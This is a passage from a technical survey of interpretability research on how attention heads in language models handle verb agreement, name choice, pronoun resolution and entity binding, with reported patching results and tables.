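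When they set heads to zero instead, the clearest effect came from L0H10, a head in the first layer that always attends to the second word of the prompt. That word was the subject in most of their sentences, so the head could supply useful information about number even though it attends by position alone. The last few layers also helped consistently, but no single head in them stood out.

One reason for the contrast with Pythia could be the scale of measurement. Let $y$ be the probability of the wrong verb divided by the probability of the right one. Finlayson and colleagues scored a component by the relative change in this ratio:

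$$\text{effect} = \frac{y_{\text{patched}}}{y} - 1$$

Yao and colleagues instead used the logarithm of the ratio. For example, suppose a sentence has Pythia-1b's average preference of 3.48, and changing the subject reverses it to −3.48. The total change is 6.96 on the logarithmic scale and $e^{6.96} - 1$, or about 1,053, on the ratio scale. The table converts a single head's contribution from one scale to the other.

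| Share of the change on the logarithmic scale | Effect on the ratio scale | Share of the total on the ratio scale |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,053 | 100% |
| 68% (L13H7 in Pythia-1b) | 113 | 11% |
| 30% | 7.1 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.1% |

Contributions that add on the logarithmic scale multiply on the ratio scale, so a head that accounts for 30% of the effect on the first seems to account for less than 1% on the second. Finlayson and colleagues could easily have underrated several moderately important heads as a result. But a head as strong as L13H7 would still have scored above 100, which would have been hard to miss.

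The choice of intervention may matter more. They do not make clear whether they swapped each head's whole output or only its attention weights. If they swapped only the weights, a head that attends equally to "key" and "keys" would have shown no effect, however much information about number it carried. GPT-2 small could then contain a strong agreement head that the test could not detect.

*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) studied the same model by replacing the heads' outputs. Three of the four most influential heads were in the last layer. For singular names such as "Alice", a circuit of 12 heads chose the right verb 65% of the time, compared with 70% for the full model. For "Alice and Bob", a circuit of 23 heads was right only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 88% for the full model.

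This might mean that plural agreement in GPT-2 is spread over many components, but Africa is sceptical of conclusions from circuits that perform so badly. The search added one head at a time, so it could miss heads that help only in combination. "Alice and Bob" also contains no plural noun, so a head that carries the plural from "keys" might have nothing to carry there.

The closest match to Pythia is Gemma 2B, an open model from Google. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) patched its heads using sentences with a relative clause after the subject, such as one beginning "The executive that embarrassed". By coincidence, the most important head is again L13H7, and it too writes the subject's number along one direction. A neuron in the same layer's MLP responds to this signal, promoting verbs like "are" when its activation is positive and "is"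 when it is negative. Another head, L17H7, pushes towards the wrong verb.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà then applied the direction they had found in English to Spanish sentences. Adding it to the head's output after a singular subject made Gemma predict a plural verb, and subtracting it after a plural subject made the model predict a singular one. This is strong evidence that the head carries number itself rather than a preference for particular English words. They also found heads with the same role in Gemma 7B (L22H6) and Gemma 2 2B (L19H3), although in Gemma 2 2B the English direction fully reversed the Spanish prediction only for plural subjects.

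Gemma 2B also shows that attention weights can be a misleading guide to a head's importance. L13H7 attends broadly to the whole context, while L17H4, a less important head, concentrates on the subject noun. The patching results suggest that L13H7 does not need to concentrate on the subject because, by the middle layers, the words "that" and "embarrassed" also carry the subject's number. The head can therefore collect it from several places, much as the head in Pythia collects some of it from the preposition.

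*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* extends the comparison to 29 languages and five families of models. The researchers used prompts such as "Conjugation of the verb walk in present tense: she" and replaced each head's output with its output for a different pronoun, which let them map the heads that mattered in each language. Within a given model, languages whose verbs change with the subject had similar maps. English mostly marks agreement by adding "-s" to the verb after "he", "she" or "it", and it resembled those languages more closely in the cases that need the "-s".

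Here too, the amount of sharing depended on the metric. The maps were more alike when the researchers measured the right form's score relative to the wrong form's than when they measured the right form's score alone. A single form's score can rise for many reasons unrelated to agreement, so we would expect this result if languages share the mechanisms for agreement more than those for predicting words in general.

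However, the researchers compared only the size of each head's effect, not its sign, so a head that helps in one language and hinders in another would count as shared. They also excluded prompts that the model got wrong, so their results can't show which heads cause agreement errors.

Some of the disagreement between studies probably comes from real differences between models rather than from method. A model with few heads has few alternative routes for carrying the subject's number to the verb. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, trained on simple artificial sentences. Blocking the second layer's attention from the verb position to the subject cut accuracy to about 50% in three of four training runs. In the fourth, some of the information travelled through the first layer, so blocking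 that one link was not enough. Models with the same design also differ: at the end of training, the leading head's score in the ten copies of Pythia-410m ranged from 32% to 88%.

### How strongly an attractor affects the verb

An attractor usually doesn't make the wrong verb the most probable one, but it can make that verb much more probable. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) measures this effect in eleven models with up to 4 billion parameters. It uses sentences like "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed", in which "were" is wrong, and calculates the verb's surprisal, which is $-\log_2$ of its probability, so each extra bit means the verb is half as probable.

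When both nouns were singular, the wrong verb was on average 7.2 bits more surprising than the right one, or about 150 times less probable. A plural attractor reduced the difference by 2.3 bits, leaving the wrong verb about 30 times less probable. Almost all of the change came from the wrong verb, "were", becoming more probable, rather than from a change in the probability of "was".

These averages imply that a model sampling between only these two words would write "were" about once in 31 runs with the attractor and about once in 150 without it. The attractor therefore makes repeated runs of the same prompt more likely to differ, even though it doesn't change the model's most likely word.

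The effect also depends on the construction. For sentences like the one about the slogan, the models broadly matched people, who read "were" faster when the nearby noun is plural. Von der Malsburg and Padó also tested relative clauses such as "The marines who the officer want to promote", where the attractor comes before the subject. People show the same pattern there, but the models' results differed, and none reproduced the human results. In several cases an attractor changed the surprisal in a direction that no theory of attraction predicts.

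Finlayson and colleagues found that putting another noun between the subject and the verb reduced GPT-2's preference for the right verb, even if the noun had the same number as the subject. The reduction was greater if the numbers differed. One or two adverbs in the same place hardly reduced the preference, so distance alone does not explain the attractor's effect.

More attractors also cause more errors. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, tested two versions of Qwen3-VL, which accepts images as well as text, on sentences with up to three nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. Accuracy fell with each added noun but stayed above chance. The same happened with invented nouns whose number the models could learn only from pictures of one or several imaginary creatures. Since these nouns had never appeared in training next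 to "is" or "are", memorised word pairs can't explain how the models chose the right verb.

Current models make very few mistakes when there is no attractor. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports scores between 98% and 100% on four sets of such sentences. It is less certain how often the largest models make mistakes with attractors, because the tests described here only cover models with up to 4 billion parameters. In von der Malsburg and Padó's prepositional sentences, the wrong verb's surprisal rose by about 1.4 bits for each tenfold increase in model size. If that trend continues, attraction errors in the largest models should be rare in ordinary sentences.

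### Which components are responsible for attraction errors

Most evidence about attraction concerns what models predict, not what their heads do. Even in Pythia-1b, where the main agreement head is known, it is unclear what causes the errors. The final model got about 10 of 192 test pairs wrong, compared with 2 at step 2,000, and the errors came in sentences where the nearby noun differed in number from the subject. Yao and colleagues say only that models are "perhaps" showing attraction. That is a reasonable reading, because if the nearby noun had played no part, roughly half of the errors should have come in sentences where it matched the subject.

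The average preference for the right verb rose from 3.21 to 3.48 over the same period, even as failures increased. L13H7 also took over from L15H7 during this time, but the experiments can't show whether the new head caused the additional failures. The two sentences in each pair differed in the subject's number and had the same attractor, so the swaps measured only how well L13H7 carries the subject's number. Testing whether it also picks up the attractor's number would require pairs that differ only in the attractor.

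An attractor might influence the verb without any attention head. In "The keys to the cabinet", the model predicts the verb at "cabinet", so the MLPs there can read the attractor's number directly, while L13H7 has to carry the plural number forward from "keys". On this account, the model would write "is" when the signal from L13H7 is too weak to overcome a local association between singular nouns and singular verbs.

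The way models learn agreement is consistent with this. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, followed Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters through training. At first the models preferred whichever verb form was more common, such as "is" over "are". They then began to match the verb to the noun just before it, so their accuracy rose on most sentences with less common verb forms but fell on sentences that begin like "The key to the cabinets". Only later did they improve on all types. The link between the verb and the nearby noun may have survived alongside the more general mechanism, but Michaelov and Arnett studied only the models' predictions, so this is a guess about the internal cause.

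A local association can't explain every case, though. In "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed", an adverb separates the attractor from the verb, but the attractor still made "were" about five times as probable. At least one head must therefore have carried information about "posters" forward to "unsurprisingly". That head may not be L13H7 or its equivalent, since the circuit in Pythia-1b failed on sentences with an adverb in this position.

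Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, looked more directly at where heads attend. They built a recurrent network with a single attention head, so that the model can look back only once for each word, and trained it on Wikipedia. They then measured how the head divided its attention between the two nouns before a verb:

$$\text{relative attention} = \frac{\text{weight on subject}}{\text{weight on subject} + \text{weight on other noun}}$$

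In "The drawer with the handle really open", neither noun matches the plural verb. Even without an attractor, relative attention was typically only 0.53 to 0.56, so the head divided its attention almost equally between the two nouns. Changing "handle" to "handles" drew attention away from the subject. So did a noun that fits the verb's meaning better than the subject does, such as "knife" in "The drawer with the knife really cuts".

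In GPT-2, head L4H3 shifted its attention towards nouns with the right number but not towards nouns with the right meaning, and L3H6 did the opposite. If these patterns affect predictions, the same noun could mislead one head but not the other. But Timkey and Linzen measured attention from a verb that was already in the text, which is more relevant to how a model interprets a wrong verb than to why it would write one. They also did not intervene on either head.

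A hand-written program gives a clearer idea of how attention could produce such errors. Bruns (2025), in *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*, wrote it in a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. The program worked out who did what in a sentence by matching it against 19 fixed patterns of words. In "The girl near the table slept", a pattern that looks for the noun before the verb would make the table the sleeper, so Bruns had to add a rule that ignores nouns after prepositions.

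Bruns then predicted that a transformer trained on the same task would make the mistakes that the program makes without this rule. The prediction was right for 96% of one category of errors. These errors involved the roles of nouns, not the number of verbs, and Bruns did not trace them to particular heads. Still, the result supports the idea that attraction comes from a word-order shortcut that works for most sentences.

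People also make attraction errors when they write, and von der Malsburg and Padó point out that models may have learned these errors from their training text. If so, a model that gives some probability to "The key to the cabinets are" is partly predicting what people write accurately, and the error can occur even when no head is weak or misdirected.

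## Heads that track names and places

When a sentence mentions several people, a model must pick the right name, much as it must pick the right noun when several come before a verb. Some researchers have looked for the heads responsible by measuring which heads attend to names. Others have learned much more by starting from a name that the model writes and tracing it back through the network.

### Do named-entity heads exist?

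A named entity is a person, place, organisation or anything else with a name of its own. Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019), in *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?*, looked for heads that specialise in named entities in a transformer that summarises news articles. As it writes a summary, 32 of its heads attend to the article. The researchers marked the entities in 1,000 articles with a tagging program and calculated what share of each head's attention fell on them:

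$$\text{entity share} = \frac{\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{entities}} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

Here $a_j$ is the total attention that word $j$ receives while the model writes the summary. About 10% of the words were entities, so a head whose attention was unrelated to whether a word was an entity would score about 0.1. The highest score was 0.27, and it was 0.24 in a second copy of the model trained from a different random start.

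These scores are less impressive than they look. Most heads favoured entities a little, and the average score across the first model's 32 heads was 0.15. Even the top head gave nearly three quarters of its attention to other words. The researchers had called it a location head after looking at its attention on a few articles, but 47% of its attention to entities went to organisations, more than to any other type.

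A high score also doesn't prove that a head recognises names. In an article about lions, one of the specialised heads attended to the lions. They have no names, but the story is about them, so the head may follow whatever a story is about, which in news articles is usually somebody with a name. Names are also capitalised, fairly rare and often the subject of a sentence, and a head that responded to any of these properties would score well.

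In a follow-up, *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, Baan and colleagues (2019) removed the heads one at a time. Except for one head that the model is designed to use for copying words from the article, removing a single head did not significantly change the summaries' ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words they share with a human summary. The second copy of the model had no location head, yet scored about the same. However, putting the wrong city in a 56-word summary may change only one word, which would barely affect ROUGE-1. The heads could therefore matter for names without affecting the score, but these experiments give no evidence that they do.

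### How GPT-2 small chooses between two names

*Interpretability in the Wild* provides much stronger evidence because it started from the model's choice of a name. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average logit difference was 3.56. The researchers used path patching to work backwards from the output and found a circuit of 26 heads. The three main groups of heads identify the repeated name, steer attention away from it and copy the remaining name.

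| Group | Main heads | Where they act | What they mostly attend to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | L0H1, L3H0 | The second "John" | The first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | "to" | The second "John" |
| Name mover heads | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | "to" | "Mary" |

The duplicate-token heads act first. At the second "John", they attend to the first one and record its position. They do the same with repeated random tokens, so they detect repetition in general, not just repeated names. Induction heads supply similar information in a different way. An earlier head records at "and", the word after the first "John", that the previous word was "John". The induction heads then attend from the second "John" to that "and".

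The S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") then attend to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and write this information at "to", the last word of the prompt. The name mover heads, in later layers, compute their queries from the residual stream at "to", so this information changes which words they attend to.

To find out what the signal contains, the researchers replaced the output of the four S-inhibition heads with their output on altered sentences. Some had different names, and others had the positions of the two names swapped. The table gives the resulting logit difference, which is negative when the model preferred "John".

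| Name in the signal | Right position | Swapped position |
|---|---|---|
| The repeated name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| A random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results fairly well:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,n$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the signal gives the right position and −1 if it gives the swapped one, while $n$ is 1 for the repeated name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name. The position of the repeated name therefore matters more than the name. When the position and the name were both wrong, the name mover heads attended to "John" and copied it, and the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary". A wrong signal from four heads can thus reverse the answer even if the heads that write the answer work normally.

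The name mover heads attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59. To check that they copy what they attend to, the researchers passed names directly through each head's value and output matrices and then the unembedding. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The name mover heads would copy "John" just as readily, so which name they copy depends on where they attend. Most of them also seem to help GPT-2 continue repeated sequences of random tokens, which suggests that they do more than move names.

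The circuit's 26 heads still produced 87% of the model's logit difference, or about 3.10, when the researchers replaced all other heads with their averages. Also removing the S-inhibition heads reduced the difference to 0.24, and removing the duplicate-token heads instead reduced it to 0.60. Surprisingly, the full model lost only 5% of its logit difference without the three name mover heads, because backup heads took over. The account is incomplete. When the researchers searched for gaps in it, they found combinations of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

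### When both names appear twice

If GPT-2 relies on repetition to rule out "John", repeating "Mary" should confuse it. The researchers tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. A similar sentence about John slightly reduced the errors, to 0.4%, so the extra length didn't cause the increase. The sentence about Mary has no bearing on who gets the drink, so an irrelevant change to the prompt caused the extra errors.

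To find out what the heads do in such prompts, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the full model with the original circuit and with a circuit that adds routes from the repeated "Mary" to the duplicate-token heads. The table gives the logit differences.

| Times "Mary" appears | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with extra routes |
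|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit outperforms the model it is supposed to explain because of how researchers test circuits. They shut off every route that isn't part of the circuit, and the original circuit lets the duplicate-token heads receive information only from the second "John", so it can't detect that "Mary" is repeated too. Nainani and colleagues restored the missing routes and found that the model uses the same 26 heads for all three kinds of prompt.

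In the full model, the S-inhibition heads no longer all target the same name for suppression. L8H6 divides its attention about equally between the repeated "John" and the repeated "Mary", while L7H3 and L7H9 still attend much more to "John". The model usually gets the answer right, but with a smaller margin. This result also conflicts with the three-step description of the circuit, because removing every repeated name would leave no name to copy. The heads are better described as weighing the names against each other.

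The order of the names also matters. When both names are repeated, GPT-2 does better if the first clause has "Mary and John" rather than "John and Mary", although the meaning is the same. Nainani and colleagues suspect the cause is L2H2, an early head that tends to favour whichever name comes first. They identified it largely from its attention, so its role is less certain than the effect.

The heads can also fail when the task changes. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared the names task with one about coloured objects and found that the model uses largely the same heads for both. But in the second task, the inhibition heads send a noisy signal that doesn't help the later heads find the answer. When the researchers made the model behave more as it does in the names task, accuracy rose sharply, showing that the model already had the heads it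 needed to answer correctly.

### Does the circuit exist in other models?

The evidence from other models is mixed, partly because researchers identify the heads in different ways. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They accepted a head as a name mover only if it copied names and affected the answer. By this standard, all the models used name mover heads, S-inhibition heads and heads that lower the score of the repeated name. The heads that act directly on the answer accounted for more than 70% of the effect that Tigges and colleagues measured at that step. The smallest model's circuit used induction heads instead of duplicate-token heads.

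In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) chose heads by their attention patterns alone and then removed them in groups. The table shows how often the right name was the most probable next token, and how many percentage points this changed when each group was removed. OLMo 1B and OLMoE are open models with similar training data, but OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

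| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Heads that attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Five heads that favour "Mary" | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Five heads that favour "John" | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different group mattered most in each model. In Pythia, removing the heads that attend most selectively to "Mary" helped a little, so Xu concludes that their attention reflects the answer without causing it. That may be too strong, because other heads could have replaced them, as happened in GPT-2, which did nearly as well without its name mover heads. The heads that favour "Mary" and those that favour "John" clearly matter in combination. When Xu removed both groups, Pythia's logit difference fell from 4.00 to −0.47, so it preferred the wrong name.

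Accuracy also hid an important effect of removing OLMoE's heads that favour "John". The right name was still the most probable token about as often, but its logit difference over the wrong name fell from 3.95 to 0.95, so it went from about 52 times as probable as the wrong name to less than three times. With sampling, the model would therefore write the wrong name more often.

Xu's figures warrant some caution. The paper reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name only 57% of the time and can't do the task. This is hard to reconcile with the 99.3% in *Interpretability in the Wild* or the 79.7% accuracy in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). Different prompts and scoring could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

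Venkatesh (2026) reports in *Architecture, Not Scale* that removing a single head cuts the preference for the right name by more than 80% in three Qwen2.5 models, while Pythia models lose that much only after two to five removals. In the two larger Qwen models, however, that head is in the first layer. First-layer heads can be essential for processing any text, so the result doesn't show that one head is specifically responsible for the preference.

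The general method of finding and copying the right name therefore seems to recur across models, but the importance of each group varies.

### A head that attends to the place that doesn't fit

The heads described so far respond to repetition and position, not to facts about John or Mary. A head in Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, responds to facts the model has learned about places. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found it with a tool for browsing what attention heads do across large amounts of text.

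The head attended from and to mostly place names, with some people and sports teams, so at first it looked like a named-entity head. But it did not simply link related names. It attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. In a sentence the researchers wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to "Messi" but not to "Modrić", although Modrić played for Real Madrid and Messi never did.

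This suggested that the head attends to the item that doesn't belong. To test the idea, Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that list five cities and state that all are in one country, although one is not. Such a sentence might be "Lyon, Nice, Osaka, Lille and Paris are all cities in France". In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city. Random choice would pick the foreign city 20% of the time.

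The head's query and key vectors explain this. The researchers computed a query for each country and a key for each city, subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key, and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting queries and keys. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

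| Vectors compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Country's query and keys of its own cities | −0.47 |
| Country's query and keys of foreign cities | +0.01 |
| Country and its own cities in the residual stream | +0.17 |

A country and its cities therefore have slightly similar representations in the residual stream. The head's query and key matrices reverse this relationship, so the country's own cities get low attention scores. The foreign city's score is unchanged, but it receives the most attention because the weights must sum to 1. Suppose the four French cities each score −2 and Osaka scores 0. If we ignore the other words, the softmax gives Osaka a weight of 0.65 and each French city 0.09. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression. It lowers the attention a word receives, not the word's score as the next token.

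The head is much harder to understand in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, and with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, it fell to 0.10. The median for the other 51 African countries they tried was 0.27.

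This fits the idea that the head responds to a mismatch between places, although here it attended from the place that didn't fit instead of towards it. It also shows another weakness in measuring how much attention falls on names, because a count like the one in the summarisation study would have recorded attention to an ordinary "a" even though the head was using information about a place.

Luger and colleagues warn that they have explained only part of what the head does, even with places. Some of the texts that activate it strongly aren't about places, and in others it links places from the same region even though none of them stands out. Their experiments also examine only where the head attends, not how its output affects Claude's answers, so it isn't known whether the head helps Claude notice a mistake in a list of cities.

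## Heads that link pronouns and facts across sentences

To continue a story, a model has to identify who "she" is and track the facts already given about her. The first task, coreference resolution, can require linking a pronoun to an antecedent several sentences back. The second depends on binding, the model's record of which entity goes with which attribute, such as who loves pie. Researchers have found heads involved in both, although the best evidence on binding concerns whole layers rather than single heads.

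### A head in BERT that finds antecedents

While looking for grammatical heads in BERT-base, Clark and colleagues also found L5H4, a head that links mentions of the same person or thing. They tested it on CoNLL-2012, a collection of texts with annotated coreference, and cut each document to 128 tokens. For each mention with an antecedent, they checked whether its main word ("president" in "the president of France") attended most to the main word of one of its antecedents. The table gives the percentage of correct links.

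| Method | All mentions | Pronouns | Names | Other noun phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest other mention | 27 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
| Nearest mention with the same main word | 52 | 47 | 67 | 40 |
| Four hand-written rules | 69 | 70 | 77 | 60 |
| L5H4 | 65 | 64 | 73 | 58 |

The hand-written rules match a mention to an identical phrase or, failing that, to one with the same main word, then to one that agrees in number, gender and person, and finally to any other mention. L5H4 is nearly as accurate, even though nobody trained BERT to resolve coreference. A neural system built for the task scored 83% on whole documents, so its score is only roughly comparable.

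The head did particularly well on noun phrases that are neither names nor pronouns, where it beat word matching by 18 points. Clark and colleagues suggest that it can match synonyms. The score for pronouns is harder to interpret because an earlier "she" counts as an antecedent of a later "she", so a head could link the two without connecting either to Anna. Matching identical words already gets 47% of pronouns right this way.

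The test also included only mentions that have an antecedent, so it doesn't show what the head does with the "it" in "it is raining". Clark and colleagues did not intervene on L5H4, so it is only a good candidate, like BERT's grammatical heads.

### How Qwen chooses between "them" and "her"

Dang and colleagues intervened on the heads that a model uses to choose a pronoun. They studied Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 28 layers of 16 heads each, using prompts such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at". The next word could be "them" or "her", and "her" could mean either woman. If "bike" replaces "sister", "them" becomes odd, because people don't usually wave at bikes.

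They first measured how the wording affects the choice. The table gives the probability of the plural pronoun minus that of the singular one, calculated from the regression they fitted to about 350 prompts.

| Second item | "Mary and ..." | "Mary with ..." |
|---|---|---|
| Emma | +0.42 | −0.40 |
| her sister | +0.22 | −0.52 |
| her bike | −0.53 | −0.63 |

People in psycholinguistic experiments are also more willing to use "they" for two things of the same kind, and for things joined by "and" rather than "with". So the model's shift from "them" to "her" after "Mary with her sister" isn't a mistake. But John saw the same two people in both versions, and changing "and" to "with" can leave one of them out of the next sentence.

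To find the heads responsible, Dang and colleagues took "sister" prompts for which the model predicted "them". They patched in one component at a time from a matching prompt that had "bike" or "with", and measured how far the probability of "them" fell. They found three kinds of head.

The pronoun selection heads, L23H12 and L23H13, act last. Layer 23 was the only layer whose attention directly affected the pronoun, and these two heads had the strongest effect in that layer. At the final word of the prompt, "at", L23H12 attends to both "Mary" and "sister", but more to "sister". In the "bike" prompts, it attends to "Mary". Dang and colleagues compare these heads to the name mover heads in GPT-2.

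The more a selection head attended to the second item relative to Mary, the more the model preferred the plural pronoun (correlations of 0.78 and 0.77 for the two heads). However, the sample mixed "sister" prompts with "bike" prompts, so some of the correlation may come from the difference between the two kinds of prompt rather than from variation within either kind.

Dang and colleagues then patched the selection heads' queries, keys and values separately. Changing the query at "at" had no effect, but changing the keys or values at "sister" greatly reduced the probability of "them". The decision therefore depends on what the model has stored at "sister". This doesn't yet prove that it has stored a group consisting of Mary and her sister, because the replacement vectors came from "bike" and might only have carried the information that a bike is an object.

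The second kind of head may form the group. Several heads in layers 15 to 21 affect the values that the selection heads read at "sister", and L17H9 has the strongest effect. Its attention from "at" changes with the wording. It covers the whole phrase in "Mary and her sister" but stops at "her" in "Mary and her bike". In "Mary with her sister", it falls on "Mary" and "with", and "sister" gets almost none. This pattern matches the model's preferences so well that Dang and colleagues call L17H9 a plurality formation head.

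The attention pattern doesn't quite match the patching result, though. What L17H9 writes at "at" can't change the values at "sister", because that word comes earlier. The effect that Dang and colleagues measured must come from what the head writes at "sister", so its attention from that word would be more informative. They present the head's role as a hypothesis, which seems the right level of confidence.

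The third kind, the pronoun interpretation head, is L13H6. It attends from "her" to "Mary" and from "he" to "John", much like the head in BERT. When the researchers added "them" to the end of the prompt, the head attended from "them" to the whole phrase, most strongly to "and" and "sister". Patching the head affected around 25% of the difference in probability, which provides the causal evidence that was missing for the BERT head. Dang and colleagues think it works as a map of who is who and may not directly help predict the next pronoun.

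They found similar heads in Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2 medium, and the attention patterns were the same in a second sentence template. But they did not try to find the complete circuit, and they know little about what the MLPs do, even though one in a late layer strongly affects the pronoun. All their prompts had exactly two items side by side, so they did not test plurals whose members appear in different places. Such plurals are common in ordinary writing, as in "John came to the store with Mary. They bought some milk."

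### How Llama keeps track of what is in each box

To resolve a pronoun, a model must find somebody mentioned earlier. Answering a question about a fact is harder, because the model must find both an entity and the attribute that goes with it. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, does this. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes, beginning like "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and end with "Box F contains the". The object comes before the box in the list but after it in the final statement, so the model can't succeed by repeating an earlier string of words.

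Llama-7B named the right object 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing among the seven objects. Prakash and colleagues used path patching to find a circuit of 72 heads in four groups.

| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they mostly attend to | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | The first "F" | Words in the same clause | Unclear |
| Position detectors | 20 | The second "F" | The first "F" | The position of the apple |
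| Position transmitters | 7 | The final "the" | The second "F" | The position of the apple |
| Value fetchers | 40 | The final "the" | "apple" | "apple" |

The structure readers gather information about the clause that mentions the apple. The position detectors copy this information to the box label in the question, and the position transmitters bring it to the end of the prompt. There it changes the queries of the value fetchers, which then attend to "apple" and copy it. With every other head replaced by its average output, the circuit was right 66% of the time. Random sets of heads of the same size scored about zero.

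The model passes on the object's position, not its name or the label of its box. To test this, Prakash and colleagues ran the model on a prompt that asked about the third box in a list, then copied the output of the position heads into a run on a second prompt. The second prompt asked about its first box, which held a document, but the model now tended to name the cross, which was in the second prompt's third box. The two prompts shared no objects or labels, so position was the only thing they had in common.

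The group labels are less reliable for individual heads. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that designs its own experiments on heads, and its conclusions differed from some of the published descriptions. They then ran their own checks on the value fetchers with 500 prompts. They measured how often each head attended most to the right object, how often its output promoted a wrong one, and how often replacing its output made the right answer more probable. Some heads didn't behave like value fetchers. The group as a whole retrieves the object, but it may contain heads that do something else or sometimes make the right answer less probable.

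Prakash and colleagues mainly wanted to know why further training helps. Two versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, scored 82% on the box task, although arithmetic doesn't involve tracking boxes. The original 72 heads alone scored 73% and 72% in these models, which is better than the full original model. The heads still had the same roles, so the training had mostly strengthened an existing mechanism. It had also brought in more heads. When the researchers searched for the circuit again in each fine-tuned model, they found 175.

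They then copied the output of particular heads from the fine-tuned models into the original Llama while both processed the same prompt. Copying the output of the value fetchers raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. However, a value fetcher's output contains the answer, such as "apple", so copying it can correct Llama whichever step went wrong. The result is therefore weak evidence about which step that was.

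Copying the output of the position transmitters is a better test because they carry only the position, and doing so also improved accuracy substantially. At least some of the original model's errors therefore came from a weak or imprecise position signal. Together with Kumon and Yanaka's finding that grammatical heads worked better when amplified, this is direct evidence that a model can have the right heads and still answer wrongly because their signal is too weak.

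### Three ways to find the answer

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that models lose track of position in long lists, where the eleventh of twenty items is hard to distinguish from the twelfth. Models compensate by using two other signals, without which they should find long lists very difficult.

Given the text "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and the question "Who loves pie?", the positional signal points to the second clause as the place to find the answer. The lexical signal points to the clause that contains "pie", and the reflexive signal points directly to the word "Ann".

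The reflexive signal is needed because these models process text from left to right. When the model processes "Ann", it has not yet reached "pie", so nothing it stores at "Ann" can record what she loves. A later search for the person marked "pie" would find nobody. Instead, the model stores a pointer to Ann at the word "pie". When the question mentions pie, the model retrieves the pointer and uses it to find Ann.

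In an ordinary prompt all three signals lead to the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues had to force them apart. They used pairs of prompts like these:

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Clause 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Clause 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Clause 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

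They ran the model on the second prompt and saved the residual stream at the last token, at the layer just before the model retrieves the answer. Then they ran the first prompt with the saved vector in place of its own. The right answer to the first prompt is "tea", but each signal in the saved vector leads somewhere else:

| Signal | What it carries over | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
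| Positional | The second clause | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |

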